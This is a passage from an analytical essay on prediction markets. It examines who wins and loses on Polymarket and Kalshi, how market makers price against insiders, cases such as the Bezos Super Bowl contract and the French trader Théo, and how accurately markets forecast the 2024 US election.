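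Adding the skilled accounts' net buying to a forecast based on the current price also barely helped. It never improved the forecast's score by more than 0.001, whether the forecast was for the event happening within one day or within three. The trades could still have been informative, because if prices adjust as soon as skilled traders buy, the current price already includes their information. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that their trades reliably predict where prices will go.

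The forecasting-market study by Bossaerts and colleagues, which didn't select traders by their profits, also found that only some traders improve prices, and the pattern held in other prediction market datasets. But the informed group in the study changed with the topic, so giving each account a single label may miss people who know one subject well and gamble on the rest.

The usual argument for the wisdom of crowds is that many people each know a little. But a person who knows one useful thing may bet on it only once, and the randomization test would classify that person as a lucky winner or, if the event goes the wrong way, an unlucky loser. The best evidence against the wisdom of crowds is therefore Gomez-Cram's other finding, that the majority's trades did not improve accuracy. If many small bettors each had a little knowledge, their combined trades should have helped.

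A group of 54,477 accounts is much larger than any panel of experts, so it is also odd to describe it as a small committee. Far fewer accounts are active in any one market, however. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several Polymarket accounts and several people may share one, so nobody knows how many skilled people there are.

### Where the losers' money goes

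The study's own figures only partly support Gomez-Cram's statement that the majority's losses fund the informed minority. Skilled winners and market makers together received a little over 30 percent of all gains. The other 69 percent, or about 70 cents of every dollar lost, went to lucky winners, whose accounts the test could not distinguish from those of fortunate gamblers. Some of these accounts surely belonged to people who had done good research on a few events, so the informed share could be well above 30 percent, but the study doesn't show that it was more than half.

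About 68 percent of accounts lost money. The best data on how the losses were spread among them come from *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), which covers 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports that the trades ran from November 2022 to March 2026 and that 69 percent of the 2.4 million users lost money.

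Most of them lost very little. Almost half of the two million accounts active since early 2025 made or lost less than $10, according to The Edge Singapore. According to a press report on Akey's data, quoted on Slashdot, a few thousand people bore most of the losses. Sizable losses were not limited to that group, since Finance Magnates reports that a Bloomberg analysis found 100,000 wallets had lost at least $1,000. Still, heavy bettors pay for most of whatever information the market produces, and the typical casual trader contributes about $10.

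Some of the heavy losers were probably trying to trade like professionals. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) reports that, according to Akey's co-authors, the biggest winners and the biggest losers both act as market makers. Adverse selection could produce this result, since a market maker with slow or badly set quotes will trade mostly with better-informed traders.

Gains are even more concentrated. The top 1 percent of profitable users, roughly 7,000 accounts, took 76.5 percent of the profits. The skilled winners and market makers identified by Gomez-Cram and colleagues are about eight times as numerous but took less than half that share. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the largest winners are in the group that Gomez-Cram and colleagues call lucky. Akey and colleagues found that traders who do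 well one month tend to do somewhat better the next, but cautioned that this may reflect which traders stay in the sample.

Edelstein, reporting on an earlier version of Akey's paper with data up to October 2025, was more confident that the winners were not just lucky. On average, the contracts that the top 2 percent of traders bought settled 8 to 15 cents above their purchase price, while those the worst performers bought settled about 15 cents below. But if researchers rank traders by profit, those at the top will have bought contracts that did well, even if everyone chose at random.

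### Paying for information or for speed

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders usually post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accept other people's offers. In the earlier version, a trader who only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them. The median user had never posted an offer.

In Kyle's model, the informed trader gains everything that noise traders lose. On Polymarket, part of the loss instead pays for trading immediately and goes to whoever posted the offer, whether or not they know anything about the event. A blog essay on the paper, also titled *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), reports that about one loser in five would have made a profit without this cost. In the paper's accompanying data, *Polymarket Users* (2026), the standard allowance for it is only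 half a cent per contract. An exchange could help losers like these more by making it easier to post offers than by keeping informed traders out, although posting would expose them to adverse selection.

According to the report quoted on Slashdot, Polymarket's users lose money at roughly the same rate as online gamblers at traditional sportsbooks, so a casual trader who was going to bet anyway may be no worse off on Polymarket. Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket does not, so its prices can reflect what those people know and give everyone else a forecast.

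The forecasts can be accurate. In separate research on company earnings, Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that prediction markets correctly predicted about 78 percent of outcomes a day before the announcement, compared with 62 percent for Wall Street analysts. Across Polymarket, contracts priced at 35 cents paid out about 35 percent of the time in Akey's data.

### If the losers left

If losers fund accuracy, prices should get worse without them. The trading records can't test this because they only show what happened while everyone was trading, but they do suggest whose departure would matter. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1 percent of Polymarket accounts make up 79.2 percent of financial participation. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders with more than 5,000 trades each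 accounted for a similar share of volume on Kalshi's election markets. The "majority" that supplies most of Polymarket's volume must therefore include many heavy traders who did not pass the skill test.

Much of the money that pays for skilled traders' research comes from the few thousand biggest losers, and it would go if they left. Skilled traders would hardly notice the loss of a million people with $10 accounts. Without the biggest losers, skilled traders could still bet against hedgers, or against each other when they disagree, but Milgrom and Stokey's theorem gives a reason to expect them to bet against each other less once everyone knows that only skilled people remain.

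The skilled traders could also be the ones to leave, perhaps for an exchange with lower fees. The others would still bet against each other, and since they supply most of the volume, the market might look almost as busy as before while its prices became less accurate. An exchange that watched only volume could miss the change.

A market might not need many skilled traders. The economist Christoph Siemroth argued in a theoretical paper that people with more money to bet have more reason to research the outcome, and that their bets also move the price further. A few rich traders can then make a price accurate if there is enough to win.

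### Research or inside access

The randomization test measures whether an account's bets went the right way more often than chance would explain, whatever the reason. Nechepurenko's examples of people who could pass it include a sports bettor who is quick to read injury news, a weather modeller, a journalist with good contacts and an official with classified information. Sports and politics each made up a little over a third of the trading volume, and cryptocurrency nearly a fifth. The 3.14 percent counts skill at predicting basketball and wars equally, although a forecast of a war is far more valuable to the public and more likely to rest on secret information.

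The test also misses the most obvious kind of insider, someone who opens an account, bets on one secret and leaves. It classifies three accounts suspected of trading on advance knowledge of the Maduro raid as lucky winners, and Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate screen to look for others like them. The skilled group may therefore include some insiders, while others are classified as lucky.

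Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and thought insider trading was unlikely to explain their profits. Most of the money lost on Polymarket as a whole therefore probably does not go to insiders, but they could still take most of the profit on contracts where a few people already know the answer.

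## Kalshi's markets on single people and companies: trading against insiders

In February 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Amazon founder Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson belonged to a fraternity at the University of Miami, and some of its members began betting that Bezos would not attend. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Is This Insider Information?* (2026), two of the bettors named the stepson as the original source of the tip, although neither had heard it from him directly, and he did not bet. The tip soon reached alumni and students on at least one other campus. Some people staked as much as $10,000. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to less than 30, and Bezos did not attend.

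The tip made the forecast much better with days to go before the game. A 70 percent forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.49, while the 30 percent forecast had a score of 0.09 (lower is better). More surprisingly, market makers as a group earned $29,274 on the Bezos contract, as Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) calculated from Kalshi's records in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*. Market makers also made money across thousands of Kalshi's markets on individual people and companies, where insiders are most likely and market makers should, in theory, do worst.

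### How market makers allow for insiders

The standard theory comes from *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985). Market makers in this model post quotes and meet traders one at a time, while those in Kyle's model see everyone's orders added together.

When one trader in ten knows the result of an event with a 50 percent chance, market makers break even by quoting 45 and 55 cents, as in the simplified version of Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. More generally, if a share μ of traders know the result, a purchase turns out to be right with probability μ + (1 − μ)/2, so the break-even quotes are

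ask = (1 + μ)/2, bid = (1 − μ)/2.

When 10 of every 100 traders are informed, those 10 gain 45 cents each and the other 90 lose an average of 5 cents each, so $4.50 passes from the uninformed traders to the informed ones.

The quotes then move with every trade. After a purchase at 55 cents, the market makers' estimate is 55 percent, and their next quotes are about 50 and 60. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), or 1.22 here, and each sale divides them by the same number. Ten more purchases than sales raise the estimate from 50 to 88 percent. The market makers' prices approach what the insiders know, even though the market makers never find out who the insiders are.

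Trade can stop if a wide gap drives away enough uninformed traders, and Glosten and Milgrom pointed out that a market that closes this way tends to stay closed. Without trades, the market makers learn nothing, so the insiders keep their advantage until they leave or the news comes out some other way. The market doesn't close if uninformed traders keep trading no matter how wide the gap is.

Bookmakers also risk taking bets from insiders. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, showed that a bookmaker who expects insiders should set the ratio of two horses' prices at the square root of the ratio of their chances. If one horse has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other 20 percent, the ratio of their chances is four, so the ratio of their prices should be two. Scaled to add up to $1, the prices are 67 and 33 cents. The bookmaker overprices the longshot because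 an insider's winning bet on a longshot would cost the most. With enough insiders, the bookmaker stops taking bets.

*Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) proposed estimating the share of insiders from the bookmaker's margin. But *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2025) found that such estimates are often positive even when there are no insiders, because margins also depend on how much competition bookmakers face. A wide margin is therefore weak evidence of insiders, and it helps to look at how trades affect prices.

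### Finding informed trading on Kalshi

Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades in 478,167 Kalshi markets from July 2021 to March 2026. They compared 15,516 "single-name" markets, each about one person or company, with 462,651 "broad-based" markets on subjects such as inflation, interest rates, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. In single-name markets, traders typically bet on which words an executive will use on an earnings call, which song will top Spotify's chart or whether a chief executive will leave. A handful of people may know these outcomes early, which isn't true of tomorrow's closing level of the S&P 500. The main comparison leaves out sports, weather and most of politics.

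For each market with enough trading, Bartlett and O'Hara estimated λ in Kyle's model by measuring how far the price moved over five minutes per contract of net buying by takers. They measured the moves in log odds because a one-cent change means much more at 5 cents than at 50. Orders moved prices roughly twice as far in single-name markets, and almost none of the movement later reversed.

A large price impact can also occur without insiders. Weather markets had an even larger one, although nobody has inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature. Weather traders watch the same forecasts and rush to trade in the same direction. Because every contract eventually pays $1 or nothing, Bartlett and O'Hara could check which orders had been right. In single-name markets, orders on the side that eventually won moved the price about 15 times as far as orders on the losing side. In weather markets, the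 event happened less often after a rush to buy Yes (40 percent of the time) than after a rush to buy No (66 percent).

So single-name prices do respond to knowledge, but the test can't show that the knowledge was secret. Many of these markets depend on what somebody says in a live broadcast, which anyone can watch. In January 2026, people were betting on whether someone from Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in the company's earnings interview. One of its chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes rose to about 90 cents. But Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase, and traders who realized this bought No until Yes fell below 40 cents. Market makers lost $85,407 during the interview to people who had needed only to know the rules and listen carefully.

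### Why the quotes stay narrow

In theory, market makers quote wider spreads where more traders are informed, but on Kalshi the difference is small. Using only quotes at most five minutes old, Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers in single-name markets traded 0.7 to 1.2 cents further from the midpoint than takers in broad-based markets. The difference disappeared when they included older quotes. These estimates are rough because they had usable quotes for only about 7 percent of trades.

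On average, takers trade about 3 cents from the midpoint. At a price of 50 cents, this covers market makers' losses if 6 percent of takers are informed, since μ = 0.06 gives an ask of 53 cents. If 20 percent were informed, the ask would have to be 60 cents. Nobody knows the true share on Kalshi, so narrow quotes could mean that informed traders are rare. Market makers' profits are better evidence that they have another source of income.

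Kalshi records which side of each trade accepted the other's offer, so Bartlett and O'Hara could calculate what market makers (anyone whose posted offer somebody accepted) would have earned by holding every contract until it settled. In comparable markets on Polymarket, where researchers can follow individual accounts, market makers did hold 92 percent of their positions until settlement. Kalshi says that big institutions post only about 5 percent of the accepted offers, and that more than 2,000 smaller market makers, including some individuals, post the rest.

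In single-name markets, market makers won on 63.4 percent of contracts and gained an average of 16.34 cents on each. On the other 36.6 percent they lost an average of 23.13 cents. Their average profit per contract was therefore

0.634 × 16.34 − 0.366 × 23.13 ≈ 1.9 cents.

Before fees, market makers earned 0.82 cents per contract in broad-based markets and more than twice as much in the markets where trades carried the most information.

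Market makers won 63.4 percent of the time, mostly because takers tended to buy cheap contracts. The figures imply that takers paid an average of 38.5 cents, and fairly priced contracts at that average would lose 61.5 percent of the time. The market makers' edge was therefore 1.9 percentage points, or about 5 percent of what takers staked.

### Paying too much for Yes

Takers overpay for Yes in particular. Prices in single-name markets averaged 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which the events happened, compared with 0.2 points in broad-based markets. Contracts priced in the forties paid out 37 percent of the time. Yes was too expensive at every price level, so bettors' familiar tendency to overpay for longshots cannot fully explain the gap.

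Bartlett and O'Hara split the market makers' profits on single-name markets by what takers bought and by the outcome. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| | Event did not happen | Event happened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takers bought Yes | +18.22 | −8.31 | +9.91 |
| Takers bought No | −11.97 | +6.65 | −5.32 |
| All takers | +6.25 | −1.66 | +4.58 |

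Market makers lost $5.3 million to takers who bought No and made $9.9 million from takers who bought Yes. If their only source of profit had been the gap between their buy and sell quotes, both groups of takers would have lost money. In effect, a little over half of what the Yes buyers lost went to the No buyers, and the market makers kept the rest.

The table doesn't show how much insiders made. Some No buyers were lucky, and others may have won just by betting against an overpriced Yes. An insider who offered Yes for sale and waited for a buyer would count as a market maker, and Kalshi's public data don't identify accounts.

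The Bezos contract followed the same pattern. Takers bought 518,000 Yes contracts at an average of 19 cents and lost about $98,000. Takers who bought 370,000 No contracts gained about $69,000, and market makers kept the remaining $29,000. The low average price means that most of the Yes contracts were bought after the price had collapsed. The market makers lost money to the early No buyers, then recovered it from people who bought Yes as a longshot.

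Market makers profited much more from a false rumour that the actor Mark Wahlberg would be at the game. It began at fraternities at Clemson University, where his daughter was a student, and spread to students around the country. They joined in more than $24 million of trading, according to The Wall Street Journal. The price of Yes stayed near its opening 77 cents until the day of the game, and market makers earned $1.18 million when Wahlberg didn't appear. That was about a quarter of their total earnings from single-name markets over the whole period, so the rumour raised the 1.9-cent average considerably. It had little effect on the 4.5-point bias, because that estimate gives every market equal weight.

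A trader who noticed the bias and only offered to sell Yes, never to buy it, in every single-name market would have earned $9.9 million instead of $4.6 million. But results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst losses would all have come where the event happened. Market makers who also buy Yes are partly protected, because in those markets they profit from takers who wrongly bought No. Bartlett and O'Hara think the added risk of only selling Yes is why nobody has traded the bias away. The small profit may matter as much, since $9.9 million across nearly 15,000 markets is not much of an incentive for a large trading firm.

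### When orders all run one way

People who know the same secret trade in the same direction, so one-sided trading may warn market makers that insiders are active. Bartlett and O'Hara divided each market's trades into $500 blocks and scored how lopsided each block was by dividing the difference between Yes and No spending by the total. A block with $400 spent on Yes and $100 on No scores 0.6. They then tested whether the average score over the previous 20 blocks predicted the market makers' profit on the next block. They used only prices between 30 and 70 cents, because trading becomes one-sided anyway once the result is clear.

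In single-name markets, market makers lost an average of $12 on the next block in the most lopsided fifth of cases and gained around $40 in the other four-fifths. The score had no predictive power in broad-based markets. A rush to buy a Bitcoin contract usually follows a rise in Bitcoin's price, which can reverse before the contract settles, whereas a celebrity's weekend plans are less likely to change.

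In the fifth with the most lopsided orders, the event happened 36 percent of the time when takers had mostly bought Yes, so it was still more likely not to happen, and 22 percent of the time when they had mostly bought No. The direction of the orders was informative, but Yes still looks overpriced, since 22 percent is below the bottom of the price range.

A market maker who watched for this signal could withdraw or widen the quotes as soon as trading became lopsided. That would avoid some losses but make trading more expensive just when somebody had new information to trade on. Quiet markets are also risky because, as the trader whirligigbear explains in *ChatGPT + $20k + Grammys*, anyone who posts tight quotes there will lose to informed traders and have no noise traders to make up for it. Kalshi offsets some of this risk by paying traders in certain markets to keep good offers posted.

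### What this means for the forecasts

Prices in markets on single people and companies reflect private information but are still too high on average. This bias does little harm to accuracy, since a constant error of 4.5 percentage points adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score, whereas the Bezos tip lowered it by 0.40. The bias hurts bettors much more. Someone who buys Yes at 45 cents, when contracts in that range pay out 37 percent of the time, loses about 8 cents on average, or 18 percent of the stake.

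Forecast users can correct for the average bias by adjusting prices down, but it is harder to tell what is driving a particular price. In early February, Yes was trading at 60 cents or more for both Bezos and Wahlberg. A true tip was about to sink one price while a false rumour supported the other, and an outsider had little way of knowing which was which.

Kalshi's rules forbid trading by anyone who has non-public information about a contract's subject, and the exchange investigated the bets on both men. Some later cases involve people closer to the event. Scripps News' *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026) reports that the bets were on whether Santos would attend the State of the Union address. Someone who bets on their own attendance can decide the result as well as know it. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly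 predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the exchange was examining a few small bets on that appointment.

If Kalshi managed to keep all insiders out, casual traders might gain little. Yes contracts are overpriced because casual traders are too optimistic, so they would probably remain too expensive. Market makers would keep the money they now lose to insiders, unless competition forced them to offer better prices. The forecasts would no longer reflect what insiders know.

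Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that these markets depend more on uninformed takers continuing to trade than on how much informed trading there is. Those takers have kept trading so far. Single-name trading grew from 0.3 million contracts a month in late 2023 to more than 80 million in early 2026, while market makers' profits stayed between one and three cents a contract. Kalshi and Polymarket have paid student influencers to bring in more customers. If casual traders stopped overpaying, market makers would have to widen their quotes to cover their losses to insiders, and Glosten and Milgrom's warning that markets can close would apply again.

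## The 2024 US election: large bettors, partisan bettors and position limits

In October 2024, critics of election markets worried mainly that prices reflected the politics, or the money, of an unusual group of people. Insiders were a lesser worry because nobody could know who would win the next month's presidential election. Prediction markets put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading polling models, which showed a roughly even race against Kamala Harris. The bettors were mostly young men, and Polymarket's customers bet with cryptocurrency. One French trader held tens of millions of dollars' worth of Trump contracts on Polymarket. Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, suggested to The Wall Street Journal that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high Trump price.

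In Hanson's view, partisans and manipulators both give informed traders someone to bet against. This helps the forecast only if informed traders bring enough money and the exchange lets them bet it.

### The French trader

The trader, who called himself Théo, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview republished by To Vima that he was a former bank trader with no political agenda and wanted to make money. Polls had underestimated Trump in 2016 and 2020, and Théo expected them to do so again, partly because some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their choice to a pollster. He put Trump's chances at 80 to 90 percent. To check that he controlled the accounts, the Journal asked him to bet on whether Taylor Swift would announce a pregnancy, and the bet appeared minutes later. The Journal couldn't confirm that the money was his own or rule out links to Trump's allies.

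Théo's trading is better evidence of his motive than his statements about it. He began in August with one account and spread several million dollars of purchases over days and weeks to avoid raising the price. Other traders noticed and stopped quoting prices when the account was buying, as market makers who fear adverse selection should. Théo then opened three more accounts to hide his purchases. CoinDesk (2024) pointed out that this suits somebody who wants to buy cheaply, whereas a manipulator wants the price to move. A different Polymarket bettor did move the price, paying up to 99.7 cents a contract in a $3 million order that briefly emptied the order book, according to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*.

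Théo also commissioned a private poll that asked people how their neighbours would vote, on the theory that they would be more candid about others than about themselves. According to an account reposted by the Grey Swan Fraternity, he had already bet $30 million before the polling company YouGov ran the survey, and the results persuaded him to raise his stake to $80 million across 11 accounts. His winnings came from people who had bet against Trump. They totalled $85 million according to the same account, while The Block reported that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had linked nine accounts to him and estimated a profit of nearly $79 million.

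This looks much more like Kyle's informed trader than a manipulator. Polymarket investigated and found no manipulation, and Sethi withdrew his suggestion two weeks after making it, when more information about the trader had come out.

A sincere trader can still push a price too far. Théo's four known accounts held about 25 percent of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and more than 40 percent of the contracts on him winning the popular vote. Over the final month, Trump's price averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket, 2.4 cents more than on Kalshi. That gap may understate Théo's influence, because other exchanges' prices could have followed Polymarket's. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) estimated that Polymarket and the British betting exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85 percent of price discovery across nine betting platforms. Comparing exchanges can't show what the price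 would have been without Théo. Experimenters avoid this problem by pushing prices at random.

### A wall of orders on Intrade

Sethi had reason to suspect manipulation because he had already studied a likely case. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports. One of the 6,300 accounts, which they call Trader B, put up about a quarter of all the money bet on the Republican, Mitt Romney, and lost $6.9 million. For the last few months of the campaign, contracts on Barack Obama were 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair.

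On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at around 30 percent of their $10 payout, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at around 70 percent. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above that level had to buy all of those contracts first, and bettors couldn't transfer new money to the exchange at short notice. Betfair's prices moved as news arrived, while Intrade's barely changed for hours. Trader B spent more than $375,000 holding Intrade's price in place from 7:30 p.m. until about 9 p.m. When Trader B stopped, Obama's price on Intrade jumped to Betfair's level.

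Unlike Théo, who hid his orders, Trader B displayed them and left them open to adverse selection as news came in. Rothschild and Sethi couldn't rule out that Trader B sincerely thought Romney was underpriced. But a trader who thought so could have bought Romney for less on Betfair, although Americans would have found that difficult. Trader B was also unlikely to be hedging a stock portfolio, because share prices hardly responded to Romney's chances. When a bad debate cut Obama's price from 71 cents to about 65, stock futures fell slightly, although the pattern from the 2004 election implied they would rise. Trader B's most plausible aim was to keep up donations, morale and turnout, at a cost that was tiny compared with the $2.6 billion spent on that year's presidential race.

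Trader B's losses rewarded people on the other side, as Hanson and Oprea's model predicts. The most profitable account made $867,000, mostly by betting on Obama. But on election night the people who knew the price was wrong didn't have enough money on the exchange to correct it. Observers could at least see from Betfair's prices that Intrade's were off. Sethi doesn't think the episode justifies banning these markets. In *Election prediction markets* (2024), he objected that a US regulator had drawn the wrong conclusion from his research when it ruled against election contracts.

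### Partisans and the marginal trader

Partisans could unintentionally bias a price by betting on the candidate they like. In 1992, Robert Forsythe and colleagues, who studied the Iowa Electronic Markets, suggested that this might not matter. Under their marginal-trader hypothesis, most participants have biased judgment, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. If partisans push a contract worth 50 cents up to 55, these traders sell until it falls back. Gruca and Rietz (2023) found that many traders in Iowa's 2020 market also made mistakes, while a smaller, more rational group determined prices.

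Intrade's records fit the hypothesis less well. There, 87 percent of accounts never changed sides, and traders without a strong lean accounted for only 15 percent of volume, not counting those who exploited price differences between contracts. Trader B posted the prices at which most people bet against Romney. Rothschild and Sethi suggest that prices can reflect news even if everybody is partisan. Good news for Obama makes his supporters buy, which raises the price until Romney's supporters want to sell more, even though nobody has changed their mind about who will win.

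The most detailed evidence for the hypothesis comes from Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a working paper from October 2026. Kalshi gave them anonymous records of its election trading from October 4, 2024, when it first listed these contracts, to election day. The traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. Returns and choices of candidate varied greatly with how often people traded:

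| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded | Share of presidential bets on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 59% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 64% |

People who traded once mostly backed Harris, so the least committed bettors didn't cause the markets' lean towards Trump. Some probably bet on Harris because they supported her, while others may have liked the larger payout on an underdog, since her contracts cost around 40 cents.

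Kalshi's records don't include party membership, so Crane and Strumpf estimated it from the vote in each trader's home zip code. Someone from an area that voted 80 to 20 for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Among people with ten trades or fewer, Republicans by this measure put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates than Democrats did. Among those with more than 100 trades, the difference was zero. Crane and Strumpf conclude that frequent traders follow profit instead of politics, and that these traders set the price because they account for 93 percent of the volume.

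The 93 percent overstates frequent traders' weight in the presidential betting, because it counts all buying and selling, and they buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. The paper's figures imply that users with more than 5,000 trades supplied about 35 percent of the money spent buying the two main presidential contracts, while users with 100 trades or fewer supplied about 45 percent. Casual traders could therefore have had some influence on the price.

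The heaviest traders could have earned their 1.5 percent return without foreseeing the result. Their presidential contracts won 50.8 percent of the time, slightly less than the 51.8 percent implied by the prices they paid. Most of their volume came from people who held both sides of a contract, as market makers do, and who could profit from the gap between buying and selling prices. Such traders can keep a price in line with other exchanges without knowing anything about the election. Crane and Strumpf accept that their data can't show whether Kalshi's traders discovered the price or copied it from Polymarket and others. The records are good evidence that local politics didn't determine how frequent traders bet, and weaker evidence that those traders were the source of an accurate forecast.

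### What one election can prove

Judged by Brier scores for the national race over the final month, the markets won easily. The four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, a small exchange that let each person put at most $850 into a contract, scored 0.219. But the forecasts can also be scored as if Harris had won:

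| Forecaster | Average chance given to Trump | Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Polling models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

The order reverses completely. With only one result, the score mainly measures how far each forecast leaned towards the winner. A 60 percent forecast scores better on average than a 50 percent forecast only if the true chance is above 55 percent, and nobody knows whether it was.

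*Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, makes this point with a coin. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a coin is biased to land heads 60 percent of the time, and that otherwise it's fair. After one toss lands heads, the chance of bias rises only to 12 percent. By the same arithmetic, someone undecided between the markets' 60 percent and the models' 50 percent should have become only about 55 percent confident in the markets after Trump won.

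Crane and Strumpf also imagine a trader who trusts a polling model and buys one Kalshi contract a day on whichever candidate is underpriced according to that model. In the national race, this trader would have lost between 92 and 100 percent of the money staked, but this result again depends on who won. The Economist's model always gave Harris a higher chance than Kalshi's prices did, so a trader following it would have bought Harris every day and lost everything.

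Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue for a trading test of this kind because an average of daily Brier scores can reward a model's mistakes. Nate Silver's model, for example, marked down Harris's polls after her party's convention, on the assumption that they would be temporarily inflated. When her polls didn't rise, the model raised Trump's chances for two weeks and then lowered them again. Because Trump won, this temporary increase would have improved Silver's average score over any period that included it.

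Kalshi beat two polling models in all seven battleground states, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent wins would be, because Trump won all seven and a single national polling error could have decided every comparison. The 19 Senate races are a somewhat better test because the parties split the close ones. In those races, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.094 and The Economist's scored 0.108.

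In 24 races for the House of Representatives, FiveThirtyEight clearly beat Kalshi, scoring 0.192 against 0.241. Kalshi's score was barely better than giving every candidate a 50 percent chance. Kalshi had opened these markets only six days before the election, and they attracted just $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf suggest that there was too little money to reward good forecasters, but they concede that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck. Sethi, Seager and colleagues likewise found that, in less visible races, some models beat the prediction market they studied.

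Crane supported prediction markets before this research. Three weeks before the election, he told Fortune (2024) that they "tend to be the single best piece of information available out there". He and Strumpf depended on Kalshi for the account records. This dependence matters more for their claims about traders than for the Brier scores, because other researchers can check prices.

### Does a betting limit help?

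Crane and Strumpf blame PredictIt's weaker score on its $850 limit. In their model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each person bets. Suppose 1,000 casual traders, who on average give a candidate a 50 percent chance, bet $100 each, while ten professionals who think the chance is 60 percent bet $100,000 each. The price is then 59 cents. With an $850 limit, the professionals can bet only $8,500 in total, and the price falls to 51 cents.

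The limit makes the forecast worse if the professionals are right, and better if they're wrong or if the big bettor is Trader B. Smart and colleagues favour considering limits on election bets because of how a rich, biased trader affected prices in their simulations.

PredictIt's records from 2016 seem to show partisans having more influence under a position limit. Registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36 percent, a gap of 22 points. The gap among Kalshi's casual traders was 7 points, but that figure is diluted because most zip codes contain voters of both parties. When Crane and Strumpf looked only at areas where one party won more than 75 percent of the vote, the gap among Kalshi users with ten trades or fewer was 31 to 37 points. PredictIt's customers therefore may not have been unusually partisan. But PredictIt's limit largely kept out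 heavy traders, who showed no such gap on Kalshi.

Another analysis of the 2024 election, Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025), covered more than 2,500 political markets. It found that 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, which roughly means that the price was on the correct side of 50 percent, compared with 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's. According to a later abstract of the paper, these figures describe prices on the eve of the election and cover all active political markets.

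By that measure, PredictIt's 53 percent for Trump was as good as Polymarket's 60, whereas the Brier score rewards the more confident forecast. The count also depends on what an exchange lists. If an exchange correctly prices 100 events at 67 percent each, it will be on the right side about 67 times, so a perfectly calibrated exchange can get a poor result by listing uncertain events. Polymarket and Kalshi listed many of these, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading weren't more accurate, which counts against the idea that more money brings better forecasts.

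Crane and Strumpf compared PredictIt and Kalshi on the same contracts on the same days. In Georgia and Wisconsin, PredictIt scored 0.193 and Kalshi 0.182, and in two Senate races the scores were 0.119 and 0.117. These differences are small, and Trump won both states, which favoured the exchange that gave him the higher chance. The evidence that the $850 limit harmed accuracy comes mostly from the national race, which is a single result.

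In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman said the study should have measured calibration. Clinton replied that its main point was inefficiency, not accuracy. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, for example, the prices of Trump and Harris contracts didn't add up to $1. Daily price changes on different exchanges were also only weakly related, which Clinton took as a sign that traders were reacting to each other more than to political news. But Crane and Strumpf say Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices tracked each other closely. Both can be true, since two prices can stay within a few cents of each other even if their daily changes are only weakly related.

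How serious the inefficiency was depends on the size of the gaps. Fees and the cost of locking up money can exceed the profit from correcting a one-cent gap, and PredictIt traders could put no more than $850 each into correcting one. DL News also reports that 58 percent of Polymarket's national presidential markets tended to reverse the previous day's price change. If that figure includes even slight tendencies, it's weak evidence of overreaction, because about half of markets would show one by chance.

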